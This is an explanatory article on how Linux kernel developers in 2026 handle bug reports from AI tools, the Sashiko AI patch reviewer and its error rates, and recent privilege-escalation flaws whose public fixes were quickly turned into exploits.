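The report begins with a temporary section that contains the list of recipients and a reminder to check the email program's settings. Some programs change the spacing or line breaks in plain text, which can ruin a patch. The user deletes this section before sending the report.

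This arrangement leaves the sending to a person, who can notice a wrong address. In October, the Zero Day Initiative apparently posted flaws to the public list by accident, including two with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, according to Slashdot.

The instructions can only help if someone tells an assistant to read them, and the people who send random reports are probably the least likely to do that. But a newcomer who knows nothing about kernel development can now get much of the procedure right by writing one sentence that tells the assistant to read two files.

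### Who answers for an AI-written patch

Every kernel patch carries a Signed-off-by line, in which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. Under the kernel's April 2026 policy on AI-assisted patches, only a person can add that line, and that person must review everything the tool wrote, make sure the licence allows it, and take full responsibility for the result. An Assisted-by line names the AI tool and the model.

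The Assisted-by tag, like the rule that AI-found bugs are public, relies on people disclosing that they used AI, and maintainers can't detect those who don't. Whether or not a patch has the tag, whoever signed it is responsible for all of it, including any part an AI wrote, and maintainers write to that person if it breaks something.

Kroah-Hartman, for example, sends maintainers patches for the bugs that his AI system, the Clanker T1000, finds. He names the system in the Assisted-by tag and signs the patches himself. The maintainers can accept or reject each change and question him about it. He also has decades of experience telling real kernel bugs from false ones, so a newcomer with the same system would need to do much more checking to send patches of the same quality.

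Large amounts of AI-written code can get into the kernel this way. For 7.4-rc5, Theodore Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 file system, submitted a large batch of changes and said that AI had generated most of its bug fixes. Much of the rest was tests for AI-generated patches. Torvalds objected that the batch was too large and came outside the merge window, but he kept it.

### Finding the right people

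The reporter finds the maintainers with get_maintainer.pl, the same script that the security team uses. For a private report about an invented file, the command is:

```
./scripts/get_maintainer.pl --no-l --no-r --pattern-depth 1 drivers/example.c
```

The first two options leave out mailing lists and reviewers, so the command returns only maintainers. Leaving out the lists matters because most of them are public. The third option restricts the search to the most specific entry in the MAINTAINERS file. If the command prints nothing, the source file belongs to a larger subsystem, and the reporter runs the command again without the third option. The resulting list may be longer, but the first, most specific names are enough.

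Choosing the wrong maintainer does little harm. The kernel's developers trust all official maintainers with security reports, so one of them just gets an extra email. A reporter who still can't work out whom to contact may write to the security team alone.

Bugs in different parts of the kernel need separate emails, even if they look alike, because different people will fix them at different times. Bugs can share an email only if they are closely related and have the same maintainers and a single fix.

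In late April, Tarreau proposed that reporters stop copying in the security team every time. He wanted them to keep doing so for small teams of maintainers, where a report can end up in a spam folder or arrive while the only maintainer is on holiday. Kroah-Hartman worried that the security team would no longer know "what's going on overall", but was willing to try. Tarreau then suggested that newcomers should always copy in the list, since the team had only ever asked people to leave it out once they were on their fifth or tenth report.

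Under the November guide, reporters still copy the team on their first report, on any report going to two or fewer maintainers, and on any report that someone has asked them to revise. They can also ask the team for specific help, such as judging a bug's impact.

Until November, the networking subsystem's documentation and the general guide to submitting patches also gave the security list's address, so people could find it without seeing any of these rules. Rudra reports that Tarreau thinks this may explain why many reports came from people who had plainly never read the security guide. Tarreau removed both references in the 14 patches that Torvalds merged on 29 November, according to Goodtech's *Linux 7.4*, an article on a French technology site. The change can't reach everyone, because old copies of those pages are still on other websites and probably in the training data of AI models.

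### One report first, then a week to answer

A new reporter must now send one report and wait for someone to confirm that it is in good shape before sending more. Reporters who ignore this may get no reply.

Before AI tools, few newcomers could have broken a rule against sending more reports before the first had been looked at, because finding a second kernel bug took too long. Someone with an AI tool can now produce twenty reports in a weekend, all missing the version number and all with the same unreadable formatting. If they send one report first, the team has to explain these problems only once. The drawback is that a newcomer who finds two serious bugs must hold back the second until a busy volunteer has looked at the first.

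After sending a report, the reporter has to stay available for questions. In August 2025 Tarreau described how hard it could be to talk with "an invisible reporter belonging to an opaque team". He said such cases were still rare but becoming more common. The guide he was revising at the time set no deadline for replies. Reporters now have seven days to answer, and if they don't, the developers will most likely drop the report.

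Seven days is also the usual limit on an embargo, so a reporter who wants a bug kept secret but takes longer than that to answer an email would use up the whole period. If the report is dropped, the bug remains. With an AI-found bug, the patch should already be on the public lists, where another developer can pick it up, and someone else may well report the same bug. A bug that one person found by hand and reported privately is more likely to stay unfixed.

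The developers have no such deadline. If no one replies within a week, the reporter can resend the message in plain text, without attachments, say that it is a resend and copy in the security team. Without that label, the second copy looks like another duplicate report.

The rules on attachments for a first message are slightly looser. If a reproducer is too long for the email, the reporter can attach it as a plain-text source file, but not as an archive, a compiled program or a PDF. If the test needs a large file, such as a damaged disk image, the reporter sends a script that creates it. Maintainers can read a script before running it, which they can't easily do with an image.

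### A worked example

Suppose the kernel had a driver for a computerised teapot, and an AI tool found a bug in how it reports the water level. The driver divides by the size of the tank, which is zero until somebody calibrates the teapot, and dividing by zero crashes the kernel. The tool's report runs to four pages and begins like this:

```
# **CRITICAL: Remote Denial of Service in Linux Kernel**
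## 1. Executive Summary
A **severe** flaw in the *latest mainline kernel* could allow
sophisticated attackers to disrupt hospitals, banks and cloud
providers worldwide...
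## 2. Threat Landscape
```

The reporter checks the claims before sending anything. She finds the same code in 7.4-rc5 and reproduces the crash there from an ordinary account. The crash happens only when someone already logged in reads a file on the machine, so the claim that the bug is remote is wrong. The source file's history shows that the code for reading the water level introduced the fault in version 7.2. She asks the tool for a fix, reads it, rebuilds the kernel with it and runs the test again. The driver now returns an error instead of crashing.

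She posts the fix first so that her private report can refer to it. The fix's header and description are below, and the changed lines of code would follow.

```
To: dev1@example.com, dev2@example.org
Cc: linux-teapot@example.org, linux-kernel@vger.kernel.org
Subject: [PATCH] teapot: return an error before calibration

The tank size is not known until calibration. Return -ENODATA
from teapot_level_show() until then.

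Fixes: 1a2b3c4d5e6f ("teapot: report the water level")
Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:example-model-2
Signed-off-by: Ada Example <ada@example.net>
```

Then she sends the private report:

```
To: dev1@example.com, dev2@example.org
Cc: security@kernel.org
Subject: teapot: any local user can crash the kernel

teapot_level_show() divides by the tank size, which is 0 until
calibration. Any local user can crash the kernel by reading
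the "level" file.

Affected: v7.2 to v7.4-rc5 (tested on v7.4-rc5)
Conditions: CONFIG_TEAPOT enabled, uncalibrated teapot
            connected, no privileges needed
Reproducer: cat /sys/class/teapot/teapot0/level
Result:     "divide error" in teapot_level_show() in the log
Workaround: calibrate the teapot, or unload the driver
Fix:        posted to linux-teapot today as "[PATCH] teapot:
            return an error before calibration"

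I found this with an AI tool and tested the reproducer and
the fix myself.
```

The report and the patch both go to the two maintainers, but only the patch goes to the public lists. The security team gets a copy of the report because this is her first report and it has only two other recipients. The team doesn't get a copy of the patch because reporters must never copy them on public messages.

A skilled reader could still work out from the patch that the old code divided by zero. The description leaves out only the command that triggers the crash and the fact that any user can run it. Leaving these out hides very little when the bug is this simple, but it hides more when triggering the bug takes a long and precise series of steps.

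The report has gone from four pages to about fifteen lines, and the maintainers can act on every line. They may still decide that hardly anyone owns a teapot and treat this as an ordinary bug, but they can do so in a minute or two.

### Deleting the code instead

If nobody owned a teapot any more, the maintainers could delete the driver. Kroah-Hartman did this in November with vme_user, which gave programs access to hardware on the VME bus, an old standard for connecting circuit boards. Rudra (2026), in *GKH Deleted a Driver from Linux Kernel Because AI Kept on Finding*, reports that the patch removed 8,931 lines from 16 files and added none. They included the kernel's remaining support for the bus itself, which was in staging, an area for code that doesn't meet the kernel's usual standards.

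A contributor posted the patch on 21 October, calling the drivers orphaned, and Kroah-Hartman agreed to take it the same day. The patch didn't mention AI, but when Kroah-Hartman sent it to Torvalds on 27 November, he wrote that nobody used the driver and that large language models kept trying to find security bugs in it. Deleting it meant nobody would have to spend more time on it. Torvalds merged the change that day and kept the explanation in the kernel's permanent history.

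Neither message describes the reported bugs, so they may not have been real. If the driver really has no users, this makes no difference, because any report takes up a maintainer's time and fixing a real bug would protect nobody.

The evidence that it has no users is weaker. Nobody reported a problem while the removal was in linux-next, but people who run old industrial equipment rarely test trial kernels. Someone may notice only when they upgrade years from now. The developers could then restore the code from the project's history, so a mistake would be inconvenient but reversible.

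Deletion also works only from version 7.4 onwards. Earlier kernels keep the driver because a patch of nearly 9,000 lines is far over the 100-line limit for stable updates. People who point an AI tool at an older kernel can still find bugs in vme_user, but if they check the current code before reporting, they will see that the driver is gone. Kroah-Hartman evidently thinks the approach is worthwhile, as he made a similar decision in August about an old driver for Moxa serial hardware, again because people were using AI tools to examine code that nobody runs.

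## Reviewing patches with Sashiko

Sashiko, an AI patch reviewer, checks code changes posted to the kernel's public lists for bugs. These changes include fixes for bugs that people found with AI. Roman Gushchin, a Google engineer who also helps maintain the kernel's memory-management code, announced Sashiko on 17 March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (2026). It doesn't sort the reports that overwhelmed the security list, which it can't access, or decide whether a reported bug is real, serious or a duplicate.

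### From a posted patch to a published review

Sashiko collects new patches from the public archive of the kernel's mailing lists and tries to apply them to a copy of the source code. This fails if the author worked from a version that Sashiko doesn't try. When that happened to a developer in May, Andrew Morton, who runs the memory-management subsystem, told him to redo his patches on top of the mainline or one of a few other trees. A security fix prepared from the latest mainline shouldn't have this problem.

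Next, Sashiko passes the patch to a large language model with a set of prompts that tell it what to check. The kernel developer Chris Mason wrote the original set. Some prompts apply to all kernel code, while others cover one subsystem and supply facts that are hard to work out from the code alone. BPF, which lets people run small programs inside the kernel, already had AI reviews by email before Sashiko. Mason used developers' replies to those reviews to improve the BPF prompts. Gushchin wrote in March that somebody now had to do the same for every other subsystem.

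*sashiko 0.2.5*, the Linux Foundation's README for the project, divides a review into eleven stages. The first seven look for different kinds of problem: flaws in the overall design, gaps between the code and its description, logic errors, mishandled memory, locking mistakes, security holes and misuse of hardware. For the teapot fix, for example, the logic stage might find a second function that still divides by the tank size. The locking stage might check what happens if somebody calibrates the teapot while another program is reading the water level. The last four stages merge overlapping findings, check them against the code again, discard those that fail, estimate the severity of the rest and write them up as an email.

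This takes a lot of computing. Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) shows an early review of one patch that took in nearly 1.8 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and produced about 2,500. In the spring, irogers, a developer who helped the Sashiko team, started a discussion in which another programmer pointed out that Sashiko gave the model very few tools. He suggested letting it build the kernel before and after the patch and write a test for each suspected bug. Without these checks, a finding is only an argument that the code is wrong, and a person still has to verify it.

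Anyone can read the results on Sashiko's website. Subsystems can also opt in to reviews by email, which go only to the patch's author and the subsystem's list, according to a developer's post on the kernel developers' social network. Some subsystems have started to add the reviews to their procedures. In April, a patch titled *Docs/mm/damon/maintainer-profile* (2026) proposed a new section in the guide to DAMON, which monitors how programs use memory. The section would tell patch authors how to check their AI review and say what they think of it.

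### What the 53% figure measures

Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs, which he identified from Fixes tags without filtering out the hard ones. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, up from the low 30s a couple of months earlier. He credited the rise to better models, better subsystem prompts and changes to the review stages. He doubted that any reviewer could reach 100%, because some bugs, such as tricky build failures and slowdowns, are almost impossible to spot by reading a patch.

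Gushchin added that human reviewers had missed 100% of these bugs. This is true, but it follows from how he chose them. When a reviewer catches a bug before the merge, the author corrects the patch and nobody needs to write a separate fix with a Fixes tag, so the sample contains only bugs that got past review. If developers posted 100 faulty patches and reviewers caught 80 of them, a test that used only the other 20 would show that reviewers had missed every bug.

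The README nevertheless says that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level. The test can't show that, because it leaves out every bug that human reviewers caught. If Sashiko found 53 of those 100 faulty patches, it would do worse than the reviewers in this example, who caught 80. It would still be useful if some of the 53 were among the 20 that the reviewers missed.

Some of the 1,000 bugs may have come from patches that nobody reviewed. In the discussion under a patch series by Stoakes (2026), *mm/huge_memory*, Mike Rapoport, another memory-management developer, counted the tags that reviewers add to patches they have checked. Excluding DAMON, 24% to 40% of the subsystem's changes in each version from 6.10 to 6.15 had none. Morton disputed the general complaint about unreviewed code, saying that very little gets through apart from a few special cases.

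The test shows that Sashiko could have pointed out, before the merge, about half the bugs that got into the kernel and that somebody later noticed. Whether developers would have acted on the warnings depends on how many false ones came with them.

### How many of the findings are wrong

The README puts the false positive rate "well within 20% range", based on a limited number of manually checked reviews, and describes most of the false positives as a grey zone. Measuring the rate properly would require a collection of patches known to have no bugs. Gushchin asked for one when he announced Sashiko, and Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory-management maintainer, replied that he wasn't sure perfect commits existed in the kernel.

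The 20% could also be either the share of Sashiko's warnings that are wrong or the share of sound patches that it flags. If 10 of 100 patches are faulty, and Sashiko finds 53% of the bugs and raises at most one warning per patch, it will correctly flag 5.3 patches on average. Under the first reading, it will also raise about 1.3 false alarms. Under the second, it will flag 18 of the 90 sound patches, and more than three-quarters of its warnings will be wrong.

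The first reading fits better with how the team made its estimate, since people who check a batch of reviews learn what share of the warnings are wrong. But several maintainers have reported much worse results. Stoakes put the hit rate at about 50%, as did Matthew Brost, a graphics developer, in an April exchange with Morton. In May, Kozlowski (2026) wrote in *Stop false review statements* that roughly 80–90% of the findings were false. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, answered that 80–90% of the findings he had seen were correct. The table applies these estimates to the same 100 patches.

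| Estimate | Correct warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| README, if 20% of warnings are wrong | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| README, if Sashiko flags 20% of sound patches | 5.3 | 18 |
| Stoakes and Brost, about half wrong | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Kozlowski, 80–90% wrong | 5.3 | 21–48 |
| Roeck, 80–90% right | 5.3 | 0.6–1.3 |

Kozlowski and Roeck could both be describing their own experience accurately, because the share of warnings that are right depends on how many of the patches have bugs. Suppose Sashiko flags 10% of sound patches everywhere. In a subsystem where half the patches are faulty, perhaps because many are first drafts of complicated drivers, 84% of its warnings will be right. In one where only 3% are faulty, the same tool will be right in only 14% of its warnings. The two men may also count differently, since one maintainer may see a false positive where another sees a sensible question. Brost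 said that even the mistaken warnings usually helped by questioning a patch's assumptions. Torvalds has similarly written that when Sashiko flags something unnecessarily, "there's likely to be a reason for the question".

Another source of confusion is whether people count reviews or individual comments. Exelbierd (2026) reports in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* that Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%, and Stoakes objected that this was the share of reviews containing a real bug. Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory-management patches, slightly more than two per review. If each review makes two comments that are right or wrong independently, a 60% rate per review means that only about 37% of the comments are right.

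Sashiko rarely repeated its findings, although he had also suspected it of annoying maintainers by reporting the same old bugs over and over. Among reviews of patches in 16 subsystems, he found only one pair of findings that closely matched, and both came from similar patches by the same author. Sashiko differs from the security list in this respect, probably because each review starts from a different patch, whereas people hunting for bugs all search the same code.

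### Whether authors have to answer

Morton started to rely on Sashiko within days of its announcement. Half a day after he merged the second version of Stoakes's patches, Sashiko flagged several possible problems. On 21 March he wrote that he would no longer take patches unless Sashiko could apply them and the author had "resolved or convincingly refuted" every issue it flagged.

Stoakes, who had just worked a 13-hour day to revise three patch series, asked him "for crying out loud" not to do this. Sashiko couldn't apply two of the series, although they applied cleanly to the memory-management tree. In another message he asked what would happen if Sashiko contradicted a maintainer, and pointed out that an AI tool often raises new points when rerun. An author could answer every question, post a new version and receive more questions. Pedro Falcato, another developer, found it almost insulting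 that a patch could go in without a review from the human experts but had to satisfy the AI.

Morton replied that "Rule #1 is, surely, 'don't add bugs'", and that merging less code with fewer bugs in it would be a good trade. In April he said he would be happy with a hit rate well below 50%. His reasoning holds up if one considers developers and users together. A false alarm might take a developer half an hour, while a bug that reaches users needs a fix, a stable update and perhaps a CVE number, and somebody may exploit it first. But a few reviewers who are already short of time have to spend those half hours, and users get most of the benefit. Stoakes was arguing about who would do the work. He thought well enough of the tool to fix bugs it had found in his own patches, and elsewhere called AI "superhuman" at tracing how several conditions can combine to cause a fault.

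As a compromise, Gushchin suggested requiring authors to answer only the findings that Sashiko rates critical or high. That seems sensible, provided the severity ratings are right. By 28 May Morton was saying that he knew of no team that had made Sashiko mandatory, "but boy it's helpful". In the same exchange he told an author to redo his patches so that Sashiko could read them, so the difference between optional and mandatory may be small in practice.

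A separate dispute began on 16 May, when Kozlowski noticed that Sashiko had given a patch a Reviewed-by tag. Under the kernel's rules, this tag states a reviewer's opinion that a change is fit to merge, and Kozlowski argued that a tool can't hold an opinion. Roeck wanted a rule that said so explicitly, and added that he had come to trust Sashiko's feedback significantly more than human reviews. Laurent Pinchart, another developer, thought the tag misleading. He said the early mistakes of inexperienced reviewers are worth tolerating because those reviewers learn from the replies, whereas Sashiko doesn't. He strongly opposed forcing patch authors to act on its reviews. Morton had already asked for a version that could learn from developers' corrections.

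Maintainers also complain about findings that have nothing to do with the patch. Sashiko reads the surrounding code, so it can report a bug that predates the patch. In June, a developer who received two such findings was already fixing the first but had to ask a colleague about the second. Stoakes wrote that similar comments had taken up time in other cases and got in the way of patches he was trying to get merged. He wanted each subsystem to be able to turn them off.

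### Who pays for the reviews

Google provided the computing for Sashiko from the start, at what Morton called "non-trivial expense". Sashiko's code is open source and belongs to the Linux Foundation, but the main service uses Google's own Gemini model. In *Development tools*, Corbet (2026) warned that Google's generosity seems likely to end, recalling that the company once gave kernel developers free phones and now expects them to buy their own. He hoped that by then developers would not have let their own ability to review code "atrophy entirely".

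Nobody has measured whether that is happening. One user of the tools, calvinowens (2026), described the opposite effect in *Neat*, saying that he often learns something by working out why a finding is wrong. He acknowledged that someone in a hurry might see this as just a waste of time. People probably learn most this way if they already know the code well enough to disagree with the tool. The danger is greater for newcomers, who used to learn by finding the simple mistakes that Sashiko now catches first.

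The dependence on one company has eased somewhat since the summer. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the developer Jakub Kicinski announced a budget in August for reviews using Meta's models. The networking developers also have their own copy of Sashiko, although its information page, the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*, still credits Google with paying for everything. Having two donors is safer than having one, but developers still don't control whether either continues its support.

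Kicinski said the reviews ran several leading models on each patch to weed out invented problems. How well this works depends on whether the models make different mistakes. In the example above, suppose two models each flag 20% of the 90 sound patches and a warning counts only if both agree. The 18 false alarms fall to fewer than four if the models' errors are independent, but all 18 remain if the models always make the same mistakes. The studies of correlated errors suggest a result in between. Requiring agreement also loses real bugs. If two models each find 53% of the bugs independently, they will agree on only 28%.

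Torvalds has backed the use of Sashiko throughout. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* that an argument about Sashiko prompted Torvalds's July message defending AI tools. Posch reports that in October the maintainers decided to stop requiring the Assisted-by tag. Reviewers therefore have even less information about which patches came from an AI tool, so checks that treat every patch alike become more important. In November, Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argued in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that the speed of human code review has always limited large open-source projects, so tools that only write more code don't speed them up.

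### Security fixes in public and in private

Fixes for AI-found bugs go to the public lists, so Sashiko reviews them like any other patch. Its review is especially useful for security fixes, because attackers can learn where to look from an incomplete fix while users remain vulnerable.

Developers who write a fix in private can run Sashiko in a local mode that sends no emails and leaves the project's database alone. But the program sends the patch, and possibly a lot of the surrounding code and its history, to the company that provides the model. According to the README, users are responsible for checking that they may share this material. Sending a fix that is under embargo conflicts with Kroah-Hartman's advice never to upload anything that isn't public.

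Running the model on the developers' own machines would avoid the problem. The programmer who suggested giving Sashiko more tools had also tried it with Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, and called the early signs promising, although it had trouble formatting its answers. But he used a hosted copy and only the smallest of Sashiko's test sets, so his results are weak evidence of how well a private setup would review a difficult security fix.

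### What published reviews tell attackers

Most of what Sashiko publishes is no use to an attacker. If it finds a bug in a proposed patch, the faulty code isn't in anyone's kernel yet, and the author can fix it before the merge. In Exelbierd's sample, 72% of the findings were about the submitted patch itself and another 12% about how it interacted with existing code.

About 42 of the 466 findings, or 9%, described bugs already in the kernel, and these appeared in 19% of the reviews. Some were trivial, such as typing errors in comments, but others concerned memory that the kernel uses after releasing it, a common source of serious vulnerabilities. Exelbierd sorted the findings by their wording and didn't check whether they were correct, so some of these bugs may not exist. Those that do are explained on a public website before anyone has written a fix.

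Exelbierd asks who is responsible for such a bug. The person who receives the review didn't write the faulty code and may know little about it. If neither that person nor a maintainer acts on the finding, it remains online while the bug is still in the kernel.

A review of a security fix can also reveal more than the patch's author intended. Under the guide, people should leave exploit details out of the public patch, but Sashiko's security stage looks for the kind of consequence they left out. If it finds that the fix is incomplete, the published review describes the remaining vulnerability, and attackers can read it while the author is still working on a second version.

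This is consistent with the kernel's rule that AI-found bugs are public. Sashiko's reviews don't include a reproducer, and attackers can download Sashiko and run it on the same patches, so the website mainly saves them time and money. Nobody appears to have reported an attack that began with one of its reviews. Letting subsystems turn off comments on surrounding code, as Stoakes wants, would keep many of these bugs off the website, but it would also keep them from the developers who could fix them.

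## Getting a public fix to users before attackers use it

Once Torvalds merges a fix, anyone can read it, but hardly anyone is running it yet. The fix still has to go through stable updates and distributions, and then the owner of each machine has to install it and usually restart. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong.

### From merge to restart

Distributions add their own changes to the kernel, so they can't pass on the stable team's releases unchanged. According to Ubuntu's *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)*, the kernel team checks that each patch fixes the intended problem, breaks nothing else and fits with Ubuntu's own changes. At least two senior members have to approve each patch, and the team then builds and tests the new kernel. Someone who restarts a server on the first of every month leaves a released update unused for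 about two weeks on average.

In their conversation in Minneapolis, Torvalds told Hohndel that somebody had explained the implications of one fix in a blog post within three hours. At its 2025 average rate, the kernel takes in about 27 changes in that time, most of no interest to attackers. Attackers can learn from a post like that which change to study.

Torvalds also argued that keeping source code secret would not prevent this kind of analysis. He is probably right, because a company must still send customers the corrected program. Researchers have long compared old and new versions of compiled programs to find what a patch changed. This takes more skill than reading source code, but AI tools can do much of it.

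### Copy Fail

Copy Fail was a flaw in the kernel's cryptography code that let any local user become root. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) explains that a user could alter the kernel's in-memory copy of a file without changing the file on disk. The flaw dated from 2017 and affected nearly every major distribution. An attacker had to be able to run a program on the machine first, so the flaw was most dangerous on machines that many people share, such as cloud servers.

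Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, found the flaw partly by using Xint Code, the company's AI-assisted scanning tool. The table shows what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Lee reports the flaw to the security team | −9 |
| 25 March | Developers propose and review patches | −7 |
| 1 April | The fix enters the mainline | 0 |
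| 22 April | The CVE team assigns a number | 21 |
| 25 April | The CVE team gives it a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 | 24 |
| 29 April | Theori publishes the flaw with a working exploit | 28 |
| 30 April | Arch Linux has a fix; Ubuntu, SUSE and Red Hat are preparing theirs; Debian and Amazon Linux are still vulnerable | 29 |
| 1 May | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 30 |
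| 3 May | Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, starts an update cycle early | 32 |

Most of these dates come from Tenable. The 25 March entry comes from the blog post *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), and the CISA listing comes from Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · "Copy Fail"* (2026).

The kernel's developers fixed the bug in nine days. The fix had been public for four weeks when the exploit appeared, but most distributions had not shipped it. They had little reason to hurry, because the only official hint of urgency was the severity score. Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, pointed out that the CVE team had scored 168 vulnerabilities on the same day, from 7.1 to 9.8, so this bug's 7.8 hardly stood out. The explanation attached to the score mentioned forged encrypted data and crashes, but not that an ordinary user could become root.

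Sam James (2026), a Gentoo Linux developer, argued in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* that the kernel's developers had known more than this. Theori's Brian Pak had said publicly that the company gave the security team a fully working exploit with its report. A message on a public kernel list had mentioned "page-cache exposure" on 27 March, nearly a month before the CVE team scored the flaw. James asked whether the kernel's developers were "honestly proud of how this went".

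Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied in the same discussion that the CVE team does not follow public mailing lists, and asked James to consider how much it has to process. He said the security team receives reports of bugs that let local users gain extra permissions "all the time", and that this one looked special only after Theori published its exploit. When Shepherd asked whether the team had received the exploit in advance, Kroah-Hartman wrote that he didn't remember, because it was "hundreds, if not thousands, of reports ago". The report had arrived six weeks earlier, so at Tarreau's rate of five to ten reports a day, the team would have received about 210 to 420 more by then.

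So the security team, which makes no announcements, had the information that would have warned distributions, but the team that publishes something about each vulnerability did not. The overload of reports probably made this worse, since a flaw that gives any user root access is easier to forget when similar reports arrive every day. But fewer reports would not have solved the problem, because the security team still would not have told anyone.

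Kroah-Hartman thinks distributions didn't need a warning. For decades he has said that people must run the latest release to get every known fix. Arch Linux, which follows new kernel releases closely, had a fix before the exploit appeared. However, people discussing the flaw online said that some older long-term kernels didn't receive the fix until 30 April. If so, anyone who had installed every update to one of those kernels was still exposed when Theori published.

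The extent of the harm is unclear. CISA cited evidence of active exploitation and gave US federal agencies until 15 May to install the fix. According to Borecraft, Microsoft had seen only preliminary testing by attackers at that point but expected more. None of these accounts describes an attack during the four weeks when only the fix was public. Some attacks could have gone unnoticed, because the altered copy of a file exists only in memory and disappears on restart.

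### Dirty Frag and ssh-keysign-pwn

The Dirty Frag case soon showed how quickly other people could turn a public fix into an exploit. Dirty Frag was a pair of flaws in networking code that together gave a local user root access. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim told the kernel's maintainers about both on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the public networking list. On 5 May a developer added the fix for one of them to the public networking tree.

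Kim gave the details to linux-distros two days later. According to the timeline in Kim's write-up, quoted by the Hacker News commenter john_strinlai, the distributions agreed to a five-day embargo. Someone else published the details and an exploit the same day, so Kim published too, with the distributions' agreement. The other flaw still had no merged fix.

In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) reports writing one of the exploits in circulation from the fix in the networking tree, after the security researcher Brad Spengler publicly drew attention to the change. Many people had assumed that a member of linux-distros leaked the embargoed details. SiCk denied this for that exploit but could not vouch for the others, so a leak remains possible. Even without a leak, the embargo was unlikely to last long when anyone could read the fix.

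The fixes also took several attempts. On 21 May, Kim (2026) announced in *Linux kernel* that developers had merged the fifth version of a patch for related flaws disclosed in the meantime. One variant, Fragnesia, needed a separate patch. Users who installed the first Dirty Frag update therefore had to install at least one more.

The next flaw, known as ssh-keysign-pwn, reached the public even faster. It lets an ordinary user read protected files, including hashed passwords and the private keys that a server uses to prove its identity, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-46333 (ssh-keysign-pwn) Linux kernel vulnerability mitigations* (2026). The security company Qualys, which found the flaw, says attackers can also use it to become root. According to Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026), the company reported the flaw on 11 May, and the fix became public on 14 May. Qualys then wrote to linux-distros,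 but someone soon published an exploit based on the fix, and the list's maintainers asked Qualys to move the discussion to the public oss-security list. heise's *Privilege escalation in Linux* reports that the exploit appeared within hours of the fix and that this was the fourth such flaw in a few days.

| Flaw | Private report | Public fix | Distributions told privately | Public exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
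| Copy Fail | 23 March | 1 April | No | 29 April, by the finder |
| Dirty Frag (the flaw fixed first) | 29–30 April | 5 May | 7 May | 7 May, by someone else |
| ssh-keysign-pwn | 11 May | 14 May | After the fix | Within hours of the fix, by someone else |

The gap between fix and exploit fell from 28 days to two days and then to hours. This may not be a trend, because Theori chose the publication date for Copy Fail, while outsiders worked backwards from the fixes for the other two. Copy Fail had also prompted people to look for similar flaws, as the name of SiCk's exploit, "Copy Fail 2", suggests. The fixes for less famous bugs may still attract no attention.

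In Minneapolis, Hohndel said that people had publicised two of the recent flaws before contacting the maintainers. But the people who found the three flaws in the table all reported them privately first. He may have been thinking of the variants that followed Dirty Frag, or of distributions, which learned about Copy Fail from the news.

### Where "minus seven days" comes from

In his slides, Kroah-Hartman argues that the traditional way of disclosing and patching vulnerabilities suited "a slower adversary" that no longer exists. His evidence is the mean time to exploit, which he gives as 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, 5 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2026. The slides don't name a source. The numbers match those published by Google and its security company Mandiant, but some are listed under different years.

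| Mean time to exploit | Year on the slide | Year in Google's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 2018 | 2018 |
| 32 days | 2020 | 2021–22 |
| 5 days | 2024 | 2023 |
| −7 days | 2026 | 2025, an estimate |

Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024) gives the years for the middle two figures, and its *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the years for the others, along with a figure of minus 1 for 2024. Kroah-Hartman may have used the publication years of Mandiant's last two results. The direction of the trend is the same either way, but the slide makes the latest figure, which describes 2025, look like a measurement of 2026, when AI-found bugs were flooding the security list.

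The metric is the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the vulnerability. A first attack ten days after the patch counts as 10, and one ten days before it counts as −10. An average of −7 therefore means that the first known attacks came, on average, a week before the patch. It doesn't measure how long attackers need to study a fix.

The average includes only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) covers 138 of these for 2023, of which 97 were zero-days, meaning attackers used them before a patch was available. Breaker Rolfe (2024) reports that the share of zero-days rose from 62% in 2021 and 2022 to 70% in 2023.

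A rising share of zero-days can pull the average down even if nobody is getting faster at studying patches. Suppose attackers always exploit zero-days 30 days before the patch and other flaws 60 days after it. If the share of zero-days rises from 62% to 70%, the average moves from about 4 days after the patch to 3 days before it, even though attackers who wait for a patch still take 60 days.

The figures are also a poor guide to kernel flaws. The three flaws that attackers used most in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft that companies expose to the internet. Attackers can reach that software directly, but to use Copy Fail and the others they must already have access to the machine. Kutscher (2026), introducing Mandiant's report in *M-Trends 2026*, also writes that the company does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct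 result of AI".

For kernel users, the time to exploit also depends on which patch one counts from. CISA listed Copy Fail as exploited 30 days after the fix entered the mainline, so counting from that fix gives at most 30 days. For someone waiting for the Ubuntu kernel whose release cycle began on 3 May, the number is negative, because exploitation came before the patch. Kroah-Hartman's advice to be able to update systems continuously makes sense either way, but faster updates would not stop attacks that begin before anyone has written a fix.

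### Canonical's faster updates

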